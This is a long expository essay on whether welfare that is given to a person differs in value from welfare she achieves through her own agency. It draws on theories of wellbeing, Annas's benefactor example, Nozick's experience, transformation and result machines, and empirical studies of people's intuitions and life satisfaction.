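# Welfare delivered to a person and welfare achieved through the person's own agency

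## What it means for welfare to be delivered or achieved

Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers use the phrase "good for" to distinguish this kind of value from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* gives the example of a painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. Most of the debate is about what welfare consists in. A narrower dispute is about how a person comes to have it, and whether a good that someone gives her can be worth as much to her as one she brings about herself. An early version of this dispute appears in Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle asked whether a happy life comes by study, by habituation or training, by divine gift or by luck. He leaned towards virtue and some process of learning or training.

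Suppose Ruth is too anxious to read a page at nine o'clock on the night before a job interview, but is calm by ten. In the first case, she takes a sedative that her doctor prescribed. In the second, a friend comes round and talks with her. In the third, she is alone and does a breathing exercise that she has practised most days for a year. Her calm is equally deep and lasts equally long in each case, she sleeps equally well, and the interview goes the same way. Is her welfare that evening the same in all three cases?

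The question assumes that one can compare how much good different events do a person. T. M. Scanlon observes in one of the Tanner Lectures on Human Values that people commonly expect the notion of wellbeing to allow such comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that there could be a general theory of how to compare the different elements of wellbeing, because so much depends on context. The comparison is fairly easy when it involves only one evening and a single feeling.

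*Delivered welfare* is a benefit that someone or something else brings about for a person without her own effort or judgment contributing to it. *Achieved welfare* is a benefit that a person brings about through her own effort, skill or reflection. The benefit can also be the activity itself, as when she plays the cello well. *Agency* is a person's capacity to set aims, judge them and act on them.

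These definitions describe the ends of a scale, and Ruth's evenings all fall between them. She went to a doctor, decided that the night warranted a tablet, and swallowed it. With her friend, she had to admit what frightened her and listen to the reply. Somebody taught her the exercise, and her nervous system produces much of its effect. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) gives an example that shows how little a person might need to contribute. A man wants the clear-cutting of the Brazilian rainforest to stop, and it stops. If he did nothing about it, he has not realised a value of his own. If he raised money for charities that helped, he has, even though thousands of others helped too. Raibley requires some causal contribution, and allows that the theory could also make the value of the result depend on the size of the contribution.

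The word "achieve" has a looser use in writing on public policy. Powers and Faden hold that social justice is concerned with achieving wellbeing, not merely with the freedom to achieve it. *Powers and Faden's Concept of Self-Determination* (2013) examines what this means for a person who has all the social conditions for health but chooses to forgo it. If achieving health only meant ending up healthy, other people could do it on her behalf, but they could not do so in the narrower sense defined above.

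### What the theories of wellbeing imply

Whether the three evenings differ in welfare depends on what welfare is. In 1984, Derek Parfit divided theories of welfare into hedonism, desire-fulfilment theories and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division "now-standard" before arguing against it. Eudaimonist and values-based views need separate treatment here because they give the largest role to a person's own activity.

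Hedonism is the view that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. For Jeremy Bentham, a pleasure counts for more the more intense it is and the longer it lasts, whatever its source. Tiberius and Li, in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2023), note that he gave equal weight to the pleasure of intoxication and the pleasure of exercising a skill. This is much like the comparison between the sedative and the breathing, so the two evenings are equal on his view. John Stuart Mill ranked some pleasures above others by their kind, and a follower of his might rank the practised calm higher, but critics doubt that such a ranking is still hedonism. The best-known challenge to hedonism is Robert Nozick's imagined experience machine, which supplies any experience its user wants.

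Desire theories hold that a person's life goes better when what she wants comes about, whether or not she feels satisfied. If Ruth wants to be calm by ten, every version of the evening fully satisfies that desire, but if she wants to calm herself down, only the breathing exercise does. On this view, agency matters to her welfare only to the extent that she cares about it. Some desire theorists look to what a person would want if she were fully informed, and they would have to ask whether a fully informed Ruth would still care how she became calm.

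On objective list theories, several things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker defends a list of pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. The evenings contain equal pleasure, and the friend's visit adds friendship. The breathing exercise may add little achievement, because Hooker ranks extended and difficult achievements above narrow and easy ones, and calming down once by a familiar technique is narrow and perhaps easy. A year of practice by someone with severe anxiety could be a more significant achievement. For Hooker, autonomy requires a variety of important options, choices that reflect the person's value judgments, and at least a little reflection behind those judgments. Ruth can meet all of these conditions in deciding to take a tablet, so the exercise need not give her more autonomy. A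 list theorist could reasonably put the friend's evening first.

Eudaimonist views take their name from *eudaimonia*, the Greek word for a happy or flourishing life, which the ancients regarded as the final human end. Aristotle identified it with rational activity in accordance with virtue. Tiberius and Li explain that a good character is not enough, because a person must exercise it over the course of her life. Modern perfectionism about welfare similarly holds that it is good for a person to develop the capacities that are essential to human beings or distinctive of them. On such views the breathing exercise has a clear advantage because it is a trained form of self-command, while the sedative works whether or not Ruth exercises any capacity. Aristotle also thought that happiness needs external goods and some luck, so his view leaves room for a medicine that returns a person to activity.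 Kant's ethics contains a related asymmetry. According to Herman (2007), he recognised only two obligatory ends, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. He did not include the perfection of others, which at least suggests that a person can supply someone else's happiness in a way that she cannot supply their perfection.

An early Confucian might have rejected the example's assumption that the three feelings are the same. Commentators on that tradition describe a "reflective equanimity", a satisfaction that comes from approving of one's own conduct. A sedative does not produce that satisfaction, however calm it makes a person. If Ruth's calm after the exercise contains some of it, the three feelings were not the same.

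Philosophers who make activity central also disagree about why it matters. According to Theunissen, Richard Kraut now emphasises activity only as far as it bears on conscious experience, a position Theunissen questions. On Kraut's view, the three evenings would differ less, but they would still differ, since an hour of practised breathing is a different experience from an hour of waiting for a tablet to work. *Welfare* (Heathwood 2010) draws a distinction that raises a more radical doubt. Someone could hold that the life most worth choosing is the most excellent one, and that welfare is only one ingredient of it, perhaps a minor one. On that view, Ruth would do something admirable by calming herself but would be no better off for it.

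Values-based theories tie welfare to what a person cares about and require her to act on it. In the version Raibley starts from, a person benefits directly when she knowingly realises one of her values through her own activity, and she benefits more the more that value matters to her. To value something, rather than merely want it, she must have a stable and informed attitude that guides what she feels and decides, and she must take that attitude to represent who she is. If composure is among Ruth's values, the breathing exercise clearly benefits her. If she merely wants to sleep, none of the evenings is a positive gain for her on this simple theory, although many of its defenders add that anxiety is bad in itself, in which case ending it helps her however it ends. In *The role of well-being*, Raz (2004) also considers the worth of what a person pursues, and holds that wellbeing consists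 in the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals. An evening spent with a friend can be part of such a pursuit.

Aim achievementism, a close relative of the values-based theory, holds that welfare consists in achieving one's aims, which comes close to implying that all welfare is achieved. Heathwood raises two objections. The Red Sox's World Series win was surely good for their fans, who strongly desired it but could hardly have had it as an aim. And suffering is bad for the person who suffers, yet it does not seem to consist in failing at anything. Both objections seem sound, but they do not rule out the more modest claim that achieving one's aims is one of the things that are good for a person.

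### Agency as a means and agency as part of the good

People may prefer the breathing exercise for either of two reasons, which they often fail to distinguish. One is that achieving a good is useful because the good then lasts. Ruth can use the exercise on the next bad night, whereas the tablets may run out. The other is that achieving the good is part of what is good about it. On this view, Ruth's life would go better if she brought about the calm herself, even if the tablets would give her the same calm now and on every later night.

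The claim that agency is useful for welfare is causal, so researchers could test it by following people who learned the exercise and people who took the drug, and seeing who was calmer a year later. The claim also depends on circumstances, since a drug that never ran out and had no side effects would greatly weaken it. Such a drug would not affect the claim that agency is part of welfare, and no follow-up study could establish that claim. Heathwood explains that a complete justification for calling something good as a means must eventually appeal to something good in itself, but not vice versa. A hedonist can therefore recommend learned skills as strongly as anyone else without accepting that skill is part of welfare.

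Hooker offers a procedure for telling whether something is part of welfare or only a means to it. The procedure compares two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the candidate good. If that life is no better for the person living it, the candidate is not an element of welfare. If it is better, the candidate may explain the difference, but so may some other good that was added along with it. In Ruth's case, the comparison is between two women with equally many calm evenings, equal success and equally close friends, one of whom calms herself with a tablet each time and the other by breathing. Anyone who thinks the second woman is better off has to check that they have not also imagined her as prouder or less vulnerable to a shortage of tablets.

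Hooker compares two lives that differ in autonomy but are equal in everything else, which is possible because greater autonomy brings failures as well as successes. The more autonomous life still seems better, so Hooker concludes that autonomy is an element of welfare. The argument depends heavily on this intuition, and someone who knows that pills run out may find it hard to set that knowledge aside in a thought experiment. Hedonists reply more generally that our intuitions about what is good for us may be useful in ordinary life and still be poor evidence about what welfare consists in.

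The division is less clean in Raibley's revised theory. In it, a person fares well to the degree that her life resembles a model of robust functioning as an agent, which includes both realising her values now and having a stable disposition to realise them. Health, rationality and good judgment support that disposition, so he counts them as parts of welfare. Hedonists treat them only as means, so they would say that a reckless person who by luck never suffers has lost nothing, whereas on the revised theory she is already worse off than she might be. One of Raibley's reasons is that people often do not know which of several possible futures they will get, and a concept of welfare that suits them might well include some security. Ruth's trained skill would then be worth something to her even on a night when she does not use it. But the same reasoning seems to extend to a drug that gave her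 an equally stable disposition, and those who prize achievement may not welcome that.

### Paternalism and desert

Paternalism raises the question of whether one may help a person against her will, which is separate from whether her welfare is delivered or achieved. Suppose Ruth's flatmate, knowing that she refuses sedatives, crushes one into her tea. Ruth's calm is almost purely delivered, and the flatmate has wronged her by imposing it. If Ruth had asked for the tablet, her calm would still have been delivered, but not imposed. A school might also force a reluctant child through breathing lessons until the child has a skill of her own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so one can hold an élitist view of what is good for people and still forbid anyone to impose it on them. A hedonist can likewise condemn the flatmate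 while thinking that the drugged tea did Ruth as much good as the breathing exercise would have done.

Desert concerns what people ought to have, which can differ from what is good for them. Perhaps Ruth earned the calm she gained from a year of practice and did not earn the calm the tablet gave her, but this does not show that either was better for her. Heathwood notes that some people may deserve to be badly off, and that their faring badly may make the world better while making their own lives worse. An unearned benefit may also be as large as an earned one. Anyone who claims that achieved welfare is worth more must therefore mean that it is worth more to Ruth.

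### What a test is

A test here is a question used to place a benefit nearer to the delivered or the achieved end of the scale. Each test picks out one feature, such as whether somebody could simply have given the person the good, or how much of it remains when the help stops. A benefit may be closer to delivered on one feature and closer to achieved on another, so two tests can place it differently without either being wrong. Names such as "gift test" and "withdrawal test" are convenient labels for arguments that different authors made, often for other purposes, and readers should not expect to find them in the literature. Placing a benefit on the scale also does not settle how much it is worth. A hedonist could accept every placement and still think that none of them affects how well Ruth's life goes.

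## A gift of everything a person wanted

In *Happiness as achievement* (2004), the philosopher Julia Annas describes a classroom exercise she borrowed from a former student, Kurt Meyers. Meyers asked his business ethics class, most of them business school students, what a happy life consisted of. All of them mentioned material things such as a large salary, a nice house and an SUV. He then asked whether they would be happy if an unknown benefactor left them enough money to have all of it at once. The students overwhelmingly said no, and Annas reports that her own students always answer the same way.

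She concludes that the students had never really imagined the things in isolation. They had imagined a life in which they earned the money, so that the house and the car were a fitting reward for their effort and ambition. She extends the point to goods that researchers often treat as objective measures of happiness, including health, intelligence, beauty, status and an above-average income. In her view, whether any of these makes a person happy depends on the kind of life the person has them in. By "happiness" she means how a whole life goes, not a cheerful mood, so the word means much the same as "welfare".

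### Why someone else could produce a state

Annas argues against two popular views, that happiness is a good feeling and that it is getting what one wants. She thinks both mistakenly treat happiness as a state that a person is in.

1. If happiness is a state, then aiming to be happy is aiming to get oneself into that state.
2. Somebody else could in principle do the work of producing the state. If the work is laborious, it is hard to see why a person would insist on doing it herself.
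3. When people imagine a benefactor doing all the work, most of them deny that the result would make them happy.
4. So on reflection people do not think of happiness as a state that others could bring about in them. They think of it as something they achieve in the way they live.

The conclusion is about what people think, and Annas says it would take more argument to show that an ethical theory should be built on it. She does explain the achievement with an example. A student gets up to go to class, goes to class to major in Spanish, and majors in Spanish to become a translator. Aims also compete, since nobody can train as a ballet dancer and serve as a lieutenant in the Marines at the same time. For Annas, happiness depends on the direction the student gives to her aims as a whole.

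The weak point is step 2, because a person can reach some states only by acting herself. Others can get a woman to run a marathon, but she has to run it. Similarly, if Ruth wants to calm herself down, nobody else can satisfy that desire for her. A desire theorist can therefore explain the students' answer without accepting that happiness is an achievement, by saying that they wanted to earn the salary, house and car they listed. Annas has separate objections to desire theories, including that some girls learn to want less for themselves than for their brothers. But the benefactor case alone is not enough to decide between her view and a theory on which people simply want to achieve things.

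### Activity and good fortune

The best-known source of the idea that happiness is an achievement is ancient Greek ethics. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book I, Aristotle says it matters a great deal whether the chief good lies in possessing something or in using it, since a person can possess a good state of mind while asleep and do nothing with it. He compares life to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to those who compete, not to the strongest or most beautiful people present. A benefactor who made a spectator strong would not make him a competitor.

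Aristotle allows that if the gods give people anything, it is reasonable to suppose that they give happiness, since it is the best thing people can have. But he leaves that possibility to another inquiry and prefers to think that happiness comes from study and care, partly because almost everyone could then attain it and partly because leaving the greatest good to chance would be a very defective arrangement. These reasons will persuade only someone who already believes that the world is well arranged. His appeal to the definition of happiness is stronger. If happiness is virtuous activity, nobody can give it to another person, because even a god who made someone brave could not perform her brave actions for her.

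Aristotle still grants that happiness depends a good deal on fortune. He says it is impossible, or at least not easy, to do fine things without instruments such as friends, riches and political power. He adds that lacking certain other things, such as good birth (which nobody earns), good children and beauty, spoils happiness. Bad luck can also ruin a life that was going well, as in his example of Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered for years and ended wretchedly. On this account, luck can take away a person's happiness but cannot make her happy by itself.

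The benefactor's money is equipment of this kind. Russell (2012), in *Happiness for Humans*, a modern defence of the Aristotelian view, points out that for Aristotle wealth and public office benefit people who use them wisely, do nothing for fools, and can harm bad people. The value of the gift to a student would then depend on what he did with it. The money would make it much easier for him to found a company or go back to university, for example. The students may have overlooked that a person who receives a fortune still has a life to direct.

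### What one person can do for another

Kant argues in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* that I have a duty to pursue my own perfection and other people's happiness, but not my own happiness or other people's perfection. My own happiness is not a duty because I already want it by natural impulse. Another person's perfection cannot be my duty because her perfection as a person consists in her ability to set her own ends by her own understanding of duty, and requiring me to do something that only she can do would be contradictory.

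Kant's argument is about duties and does not show that perfection is part of a person's welfare. He also uses "happiness" in a different sense from Annas, to mean roughly contentment with one's condition. Other people can contribute to that, so he would readily accept that a benefactor might make the students happy. His disagreement with Annas about whether happiness can come from somebody else is therefore partly verbal, since both hold that there is something of great importance in a life that only the person living it can supply.

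The asymmetry makes it fairly clear what one person can give another. A person can give someone money, medicine, company, free time or a pleasant feeling, and can remove an obstacle such as a debt. A teacher can also give Spanish lessons, although the student has to do the practising. But the teacher cannot set the student's end of becoming a translator. He can recommend it, and a manipulative teacher might even cause her to adopt it, but then he has chosen her end for her. Parents and teachers do provide the conditions for people to become capable of setting ends, and this is consistent with Kant's argument, but each person still has to set the ends herself.

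### The gift test

These arguments suggest testing a good by asking whether it would still make a person's life go well if someone gave it to her. A good can fail this test because nobody could give it to her, as with virtuous activity. It can also fail because it is worth less to someone who did not earn it, which is apparently how the students felt about the house.

The students' own example was money, and a gift of money can do more good than their answer suggests. If a stranger clears a debt that a woman has been working nights to pay off, her life goes much better from that day, and the money is as useful to her as if she had earned it. Meyers asked whether the gift would *make* the students happy, and a student could say no while still thinking that it would improve his life enormously. It is more informative to ask whether the gift would do a person as much good as the same thing earned.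 It would if the person needed to pay rent, but not if their ambition was to build a successful business.

Health is an even clearer example of something that can be good for a person without her having achieved it. A child vaccinated in infancy has contributed nothing to her immunity, and it would be odd to say that she is worse off than if she had earned it. An adult who regains the use of her arm through months of physiotherapy may also have achieved something, but that achievement is a separate good and doesn't make the arm work any better. Annas includes health among the things that do not settle whether a person is happy, which is compatible with health being good for a person however she got it.

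Friendship fails the gift test, because a benefactor can introduce two people and pay for their dinner but cannot give either of them a friend. Russell treats friendship as an activity that cannot be separated from the particular friend, so a person has to take part in it herself. If the benefactor secretly paid someone to act as her friend, she might enjoy the company very much, but she would not have a friendship. Yet she hardly achieves friendship by her own effort, since her friend has to give affection freely and may be driven away if she tries too hard to earn it. So a good can fail the gift test and still come to a person largely from somebody else.

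Whether a calm mood passes the test depends on how we describe it. Ruth's doctor can give her an hour without anxiety in a tablet, but nobody can give her composure, if that means steadying herself. Both descriptions fit the evening when she does her breathing exercise. Many other goods can also be described either as a state the person is in or as something she does. A hedonist will choose the first description and an Aristotelian the second, and the test cannot show which description captures what matters for welfare.

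*Virtue, Happiness, and Emotion* (Kauppinen 2022) raises a similar problem about the word "happiness". Annas and Russell begin with the idea of a final end, for the sake of which a person pursues everything else, and they call whatever best fits that role "happiness". Kauppinen thinks this stretches the word beyond recognition, and that the role better suits "the good life", or the life most worth choosing. He holds that a person is happy roughly to the extent that her experiences of what matters to her feel good on balance. Acting well tends to make people happy, because it makes success and good relationships more likely, but happiness does not consist in acting well. If he is right, the benefactor might well have made the students happy, and their answer was about which life they would most want to have led. A further argument would be needed to show that such a life is also the best one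 *for* them.

### What the students' answer shows

The classroom evidence is informal. Annas gives no figures, only the word "overwhelmingly", and does not say how many classes she has asked. The students answered a hypothetical question in front of a teacher and their classmates, directly after naming a car as part of a happy life, and some of them may have wanted to sound less shallow. They were also predicting how a gift would affect them, so people who have inherited money or won a lottery would be better sources. Business students are also a rather unusual group, since many of them presumably chose their course hoping to earn a fortune.

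A student might also say no because he expects to be bored, or to feel guilty whenever a friend visits the house. A hedonist can accept these reasons, since both are predictions about how he would feel.

Or he might be thinking about desert. Annas describes the house and the car as an "appropriate reward" for effort, so the students may have been judging that an unearned house is unfair rather than that it is worth less to its owner. Two variations on the case would help to separate desert from achievement. In one, a woman works for ten years, her employer steals her wages, and a stranger who knows nothing of the theft happens to send her the same sum. She deserves the money, but her work did not get it for her. In the other, a burglar uses great skill and patience to get a house he does not deserve. Someone who thinks that the money would make the woman happy but the house would not make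 the burglar happy is probably responding to desert. An Aristotelian would not envy the burglar either, because the activity has to be virtuous, so the woman's case is more revealing, but Annas does not report trying one like it.

### People who have come to expect less

Annas considers the objection that her view is unrealistically high-minded, since many people seem to think of happiness as a pleasant state and do not much care who produces it. She replies that low expectations should not lead us to lower our ideals. A person who thinks he has little control over the shape of his life will naturally not think of happiness as something he can achieve, and he may settle for the idea that others can bestow it.

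This is plausible, but the same kind of explanation could apply to the business students. They have been told for years that success is in their hands, so they might well overrate the importance of earning things. Neither explanation shows whether the belief it explains is true.

The reply suggests that a sense of control should matter less to the reported wellbeing of people with fewer means, which can be tested. In *Happy Peasants and Frustrated Achievers*, Graham and Nikolova (2013) examined a closely related hypothesis using data from 2009 to 2012 from the Gallup World Poll, an annual survey of roughly 140 countries. Gallup asks people to rate their lives as a whole on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible life. It also asks whether they felt happiness, stress or anger the day before. One of several measures of agency in the study was whether people said they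 were satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their lives. Graham and Nikolova controlled for income, education, employment, age and other characteristics, and divided the respondents into fifths by income.

In the poorest fifth, being satisfied with one's freedom was associated with about 19% higher odds of being on a higher rung of the ladder, compared with about 43% in the richest fifth. (These percentages are converted from the published coefficients, 0.170 and 0.359.) This difference seems to support Annas, but the association rises unevenly with income. The middle fifth is barely above the poorest, and Graham and Nikolova saw no clear pattern across the five groups. Satisfaction with freedom was also linked to happiness the day before almost exactly as strongly in the poorest fifth as in the richest. The link between the ladder and believing that people can get ahead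 by working hard did grow stronger at each step up in income, as expected.

Graham and Nikolova also suggest that freedom might count for less among the poorest because they lack the means to use it. Annas's account is that such people have lowered their sights, but on this explanation they may be judging their situation quite accurately, and the remedy would be the equipment that Aristotle said people need. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

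*Bentham or Aristotle in the Development Process* (Graham and Nikolova, 2014), a later version of the work with 339,933 respondents, compared regions. Satisfaction with freedom accounted for about 16% of the variation in ladder scores that its model explained in fifteen richer European Union countries, 8% in the formerly socialist countries and 4% in Latin America and the Caribbean. This fits the idea that freedom matters more where people are better off, but it fits less well with the idea that people who lack control stop caring about it. About 78% of Latin American and Caribbean respondents were satisfied with their freedom, compared with 64% in the formerly socialist countries, yet satisfaction with freedom accounted for half as much of the explained variation among them.

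The worldwide results give mixed support to the view that welfare has to be achieved. Income, education, employment, health, belief in hard work and satisfaction with freedom together accounted for about 40% of the explained variation in ladder scores. Income, which a benefactor could supply, made up the largest share of this at 27 points, while satisfaction with freedom made up only about 3. When Graham and Nikolova looked at whether people felt that their lives had meaning and purpose, income accounted for 2% of the explained variation, while health, belief in hard work and satisfaction with freedom accounted for 29%. But the model explained only 9% of the variation in answers to that question, and a sense of purpose may make people feel free, rather than the other way round.

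People who improve their own position are not always pleased with the result. In Gallup's interview *Development, Policy Could Use a Little Happiness*, Carol Graham recalls studying people in Peru who were moving out of poverty. More than half of those who had risen the most said they were unhappy or very unhappy with their situation. She called them "frustrated achievers". Graham and Nikolova think that gaining agency can be unpleasant because it brings uncertainty and new people to compare oneself with. Annas could reply that a person may be achieving a happy life without enjoying it yet, but she would have to explain how long that can go on.

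None of these results bears directly on the benefactor case. Gallup interviewed different people each year, so the data show correlations, not causes. A cheerful temperament, for example, might make a person report both more freedom and a better life. Being satisfied with one's freedom is also different from having earned what one has. A closer test would compare people who earned their income with people who inherited the same amount, but Graham and Nikolova used a single figure for household income.

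## Machines that supply experiences, character and results

Annas's benefactor could give only what money buys. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined three machines that could supply far more. He designed each new machine to provide something the previous one left out.

Nozick began with the experience machine. Neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank, so that she feels as if she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While she is in the tank, she believes that it is really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so she need not stay out to look after them. In his 1989 version, the machine runs for the rest of the person's life, without breaks.

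Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he suggested three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. For example, the machine could give a woman who wants to restore an overgrown orchard the feeling of pruning the trees and the taste of the apples, but there would be no orchard, and she would not have pruned anything.

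Nozick's transformation machine would turn its user into whatever sort of person she wants to be, provided that she remains herself. It could make the woman patient and an expert on fruit trees. Nozick thought that surely nobody would use it and then climb into the experience machine's tank, and he concluded that something matters besides a person's experiences and her character. He did not discuss someone who uses the transformation machine and then goes to work. She would skip only the years of learning, and would still have an orchard to restore and do the pruning herself.

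Perhaps people also want to make a difference in the world. Nozick therefore imagined the result machine, which "produces in the world any result you would produce". It also adds to any joint effort whatever its user would have contributed. With this machine, the orchard would recover exactly as if the woman had worked on it for ten years.

Nozick described the result machine in one sentence and did not say where its user is while it runs. *The Experience Machine*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, combines all three machines in one example. The user becomes a talented doctor, the result machine produces a cure for the common cold, and the user then has the experience of discovering it. The talent and the cure are real, but the user did not discover the cure.

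A person could use the result machine without entering the tank, however. The woman could stay at home with her family, watch the orchard recover and know how it happened. Her beliefs would be true, her friends would be real, and she could eat the apples. Because only her own work would be missing, the result machine is the most useful of Nozick's inventions for asking whether agency is part of welfare, although philosophers have written far more about the tank.

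### The replacement test

Nozick found the machines most disturbing for "their living of our lives for us". He wondered whether it was a mistake to look for further functions that no machine could perform. Whenever a critic names a good that the existing machines leave out, someone can imagine another machine that supplies it. But no machine could supply a person's living her own life. Nozick suggested that perhaps we want to "live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality". He did not develop the idea, though he thought it had surprising connections with free will and causal accounts of knowledge.

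His diagnosis suggests the replacement test, which an activity passes if a machine could do it for the person without her losing anything of value. Washing up passes for almost everyone. Dialysis passes too, since a patient loses nothing of value by having a machine filter her blood. Playing the cello fails, because a cellist who enjoys playing would not accept a recording as a substitute, however good it was.

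The gift test gives a different result in some of these cases because it concerns the good a person receives, while the replacement test concerns what she would otherwise have done. A meal is equally nourishing whoever cooks it, so it passes the gift test. But a man who loves cooking loses something when a machine does it for him, and his neighbour, who hates cooking, does not. A desire theorist would say that the two men differ only in what they want. Nozick, by contrast, thought in 1989 that contact with reality was important whether or not people desire it.

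One weakness of the test is that it is applied to one activity at a time, although it also matters what else the person is still doing. A washing machine, a calculator and a car that parks itself may each pass, partly because each frees its owner to do something else. If machines took over those other activities too, she could lose very little at each step and end up with nothing to do. Nozick was asking about a whole life, and he later allowed that the experience machine might be quite acceptable in limited doses.

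### Contact with reality and one's own activity

Nozick's phrase about living "ourselves, in contact with reality" combines two things that a machine might take away, our agency and our contact with reality. Discussions of the experience machine often treat them as one, which is easy to do because a person in the tank loses both.

| Machine | What it supplies | Contact with reality | The person's own activity |
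|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | Any experience she wants | Lost | Lost, though she seems to herself to act |
| Transformation machine | Any character she wants | Kept | Kept, except for the work of becoming that person |
| Result machine | Any result she would have produced | Kept | Lost |

*The Desire Machine* describes another way to become inactive while staying in the real world. Minor neurosurgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. She goes home with all her desires satisfied, has no reason to change anything, and sinks into lethargy. The paper concludes that this is arguably worse than the tank, because she is pitiable for the kind of person she has become and not just for her circumstances.

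In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) considers a tank that gives its user better apparent options and leaves her to choose among them. She would make real decisions in a simulated world. If she solved a chess problem there, she would really have solved it, but she could not restore a real orchard.

Nozick had a reason for keeping acting and contact with reality together. By 1989 he was saying that people want particular kinds of contact with reality, including exploring it, responding to it and altering it. On that view, acting is one form of contact, but seeing the world accurately is another, and the woman with the result machine still has that.

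### What Nozick was arguing

Philosophers often cite the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism without setting out the argument. Bramble reconstructs it in three lines.

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. Hedonism implies that plugging in would be best for her.
3. So hedonism is false.

Bramble thinks Nozick asked "Would you plug in?" only to make the first premise of his argument vivid, and simply expected readers to find that premise plausible. On this reading, Nozick did not infer that refusing is better for people from the fact that they would refuse. That inference would be weak, since people can want things that are bad for them, and it would assume that welfare depends on getting what one wants, which a hedonist denies.

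Bramble suggests treating the machine as an objection to desire theories as well as hedonism. A few people say that they do not care about reality and would happily plug in. A desire theorist has to accept that plugging in would be best for them, but most of us feel that these people are making a mistake.

Fred Feldman, a hedonist whom Bramble quotes, disagrees with him about what Nozick meant. Feldman points out that Nozick never mentions welfare in the 1974 passage and writes almost entirely about what "matters to us", which sounds like a claim about psychology. Bramble relies more on the 1989 text, where Nozick asked whether plugging in "would constitute the very best life". The later wording supports Bramble, though Nozick's purpose may have changed in the fifteen years between the two texts.

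A similar argument applies to the result machine. If leaving everything to it would not be best for the woman with the orchard, then her welfare cannot consist only in her feelings and the state of the world around her. This conclusion is broader than Nozick's because it also counts against a theory that includes true beliefs and real results in welfare, along with pleasure, but gives no weight to who brought the results about. The first premise is less secure, though. Many people would gladly let a machine prune their trees, and they may hesitate only when they imagine it producing everything they would ever have accomplished.

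### What people say about the machines

Most people refuse Nozick's original offer. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) ran several experiments to find a version of the scenario that was relatively free of bias. Only 16% of the 79 people who read Nozick's 1974 version said they would plug in. Some people refuse for reasons other than a preference for reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused seemed to be ignoring the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people. Löhr (2018) found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39% of the laypeople.

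Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refused to enter the machine because of *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer the way things are simply because they are that way. If so, people who think they are already in a machine should be reluctant to leave it. In "If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?" (2010), De Brigard asked undergraduates to imagine a stranger coming to the door on a Saturday morning and telling them that their whole life so far had been a program. In the wording that *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, the stranger apologises because someone else should have been connected. The students could stay in the machine and forget the conversation, or go back to their "real life".

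De Brigard told one group nothing about that real life. He told another that they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of the first group chose reality, compared with 13% of the prisoners and 50% of the artists. Each group had only 24 students (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*), so the gap between 54% and 50% is one student. Some sources, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give the 13% alone as De Brigard's result, but it comes from the prison version, in which people had an obvious reason to stay in the machine.

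De Brigard's reversal creates its own bias, because the machine is the status quo for students who imagine they have always lived in it. Even so, about half of those who were not facing prison chose to leave, which suggests that reality had some appeal for them. Weijers has since suggested that the other half may have stayed for a different reason, because leaving would have meant losing everyone they knew.

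In his own experiments, Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions by asking about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life either in reality or in the machine. Weijers asked 82 people what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and 54.5% chose the machine.

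That is nearly 40 points more than for Nozick's version, which Weijers changed in stages. Tidying up the scenario accounted for about 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally for another 12. The last stage measures status quo bias most directly, so the bias seems to be real but only part of the explanation.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that life in Boris's machine is also far more enjoyable than his real life. Someone who believes that reality is good for people could still choose the machine for him if she thought the extra pleasure outweighed that good. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people online. This time 73 (90%) chose the real life.

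The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the hedonist's answer. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. People with no preference should also have split roughly evenly between the two boxes. These replies are fair, but they don't solve what critics call the "freebie problem". If Boris loses no pleasure by living in reality, anyone even slightly unsure about hedonism has a reason to choose reality for him, just in case.

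Weijers returned to the question in 2018 with larger online samples. He asked people to imagine being offered, in 2062, a permanent place in a machine where they would meet only simulated people. Of 140 respondents, 42% thought that accepting would be best for them. A second group of 101 was also told that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own separate machines, and 68% of that group would accept. People may therefore value reality in large part because of the other people in it. Weijers presented these results in workshop slides, and they need replication.

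Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the tank with something more familiar, a pill. In their study, 29% of people accepted the experience machine, but 53% accepted an "experience pill". The pill changes how a person feels but not how she perceives the world, so she keeps her surroundings and activities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choice is then between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation, which is closer to Nozick's later remark that happiness should be a fitting response to a life. Hindriks and Douven also offered a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. It resembles the transformation machine because the person who takes it must still do everything herself.

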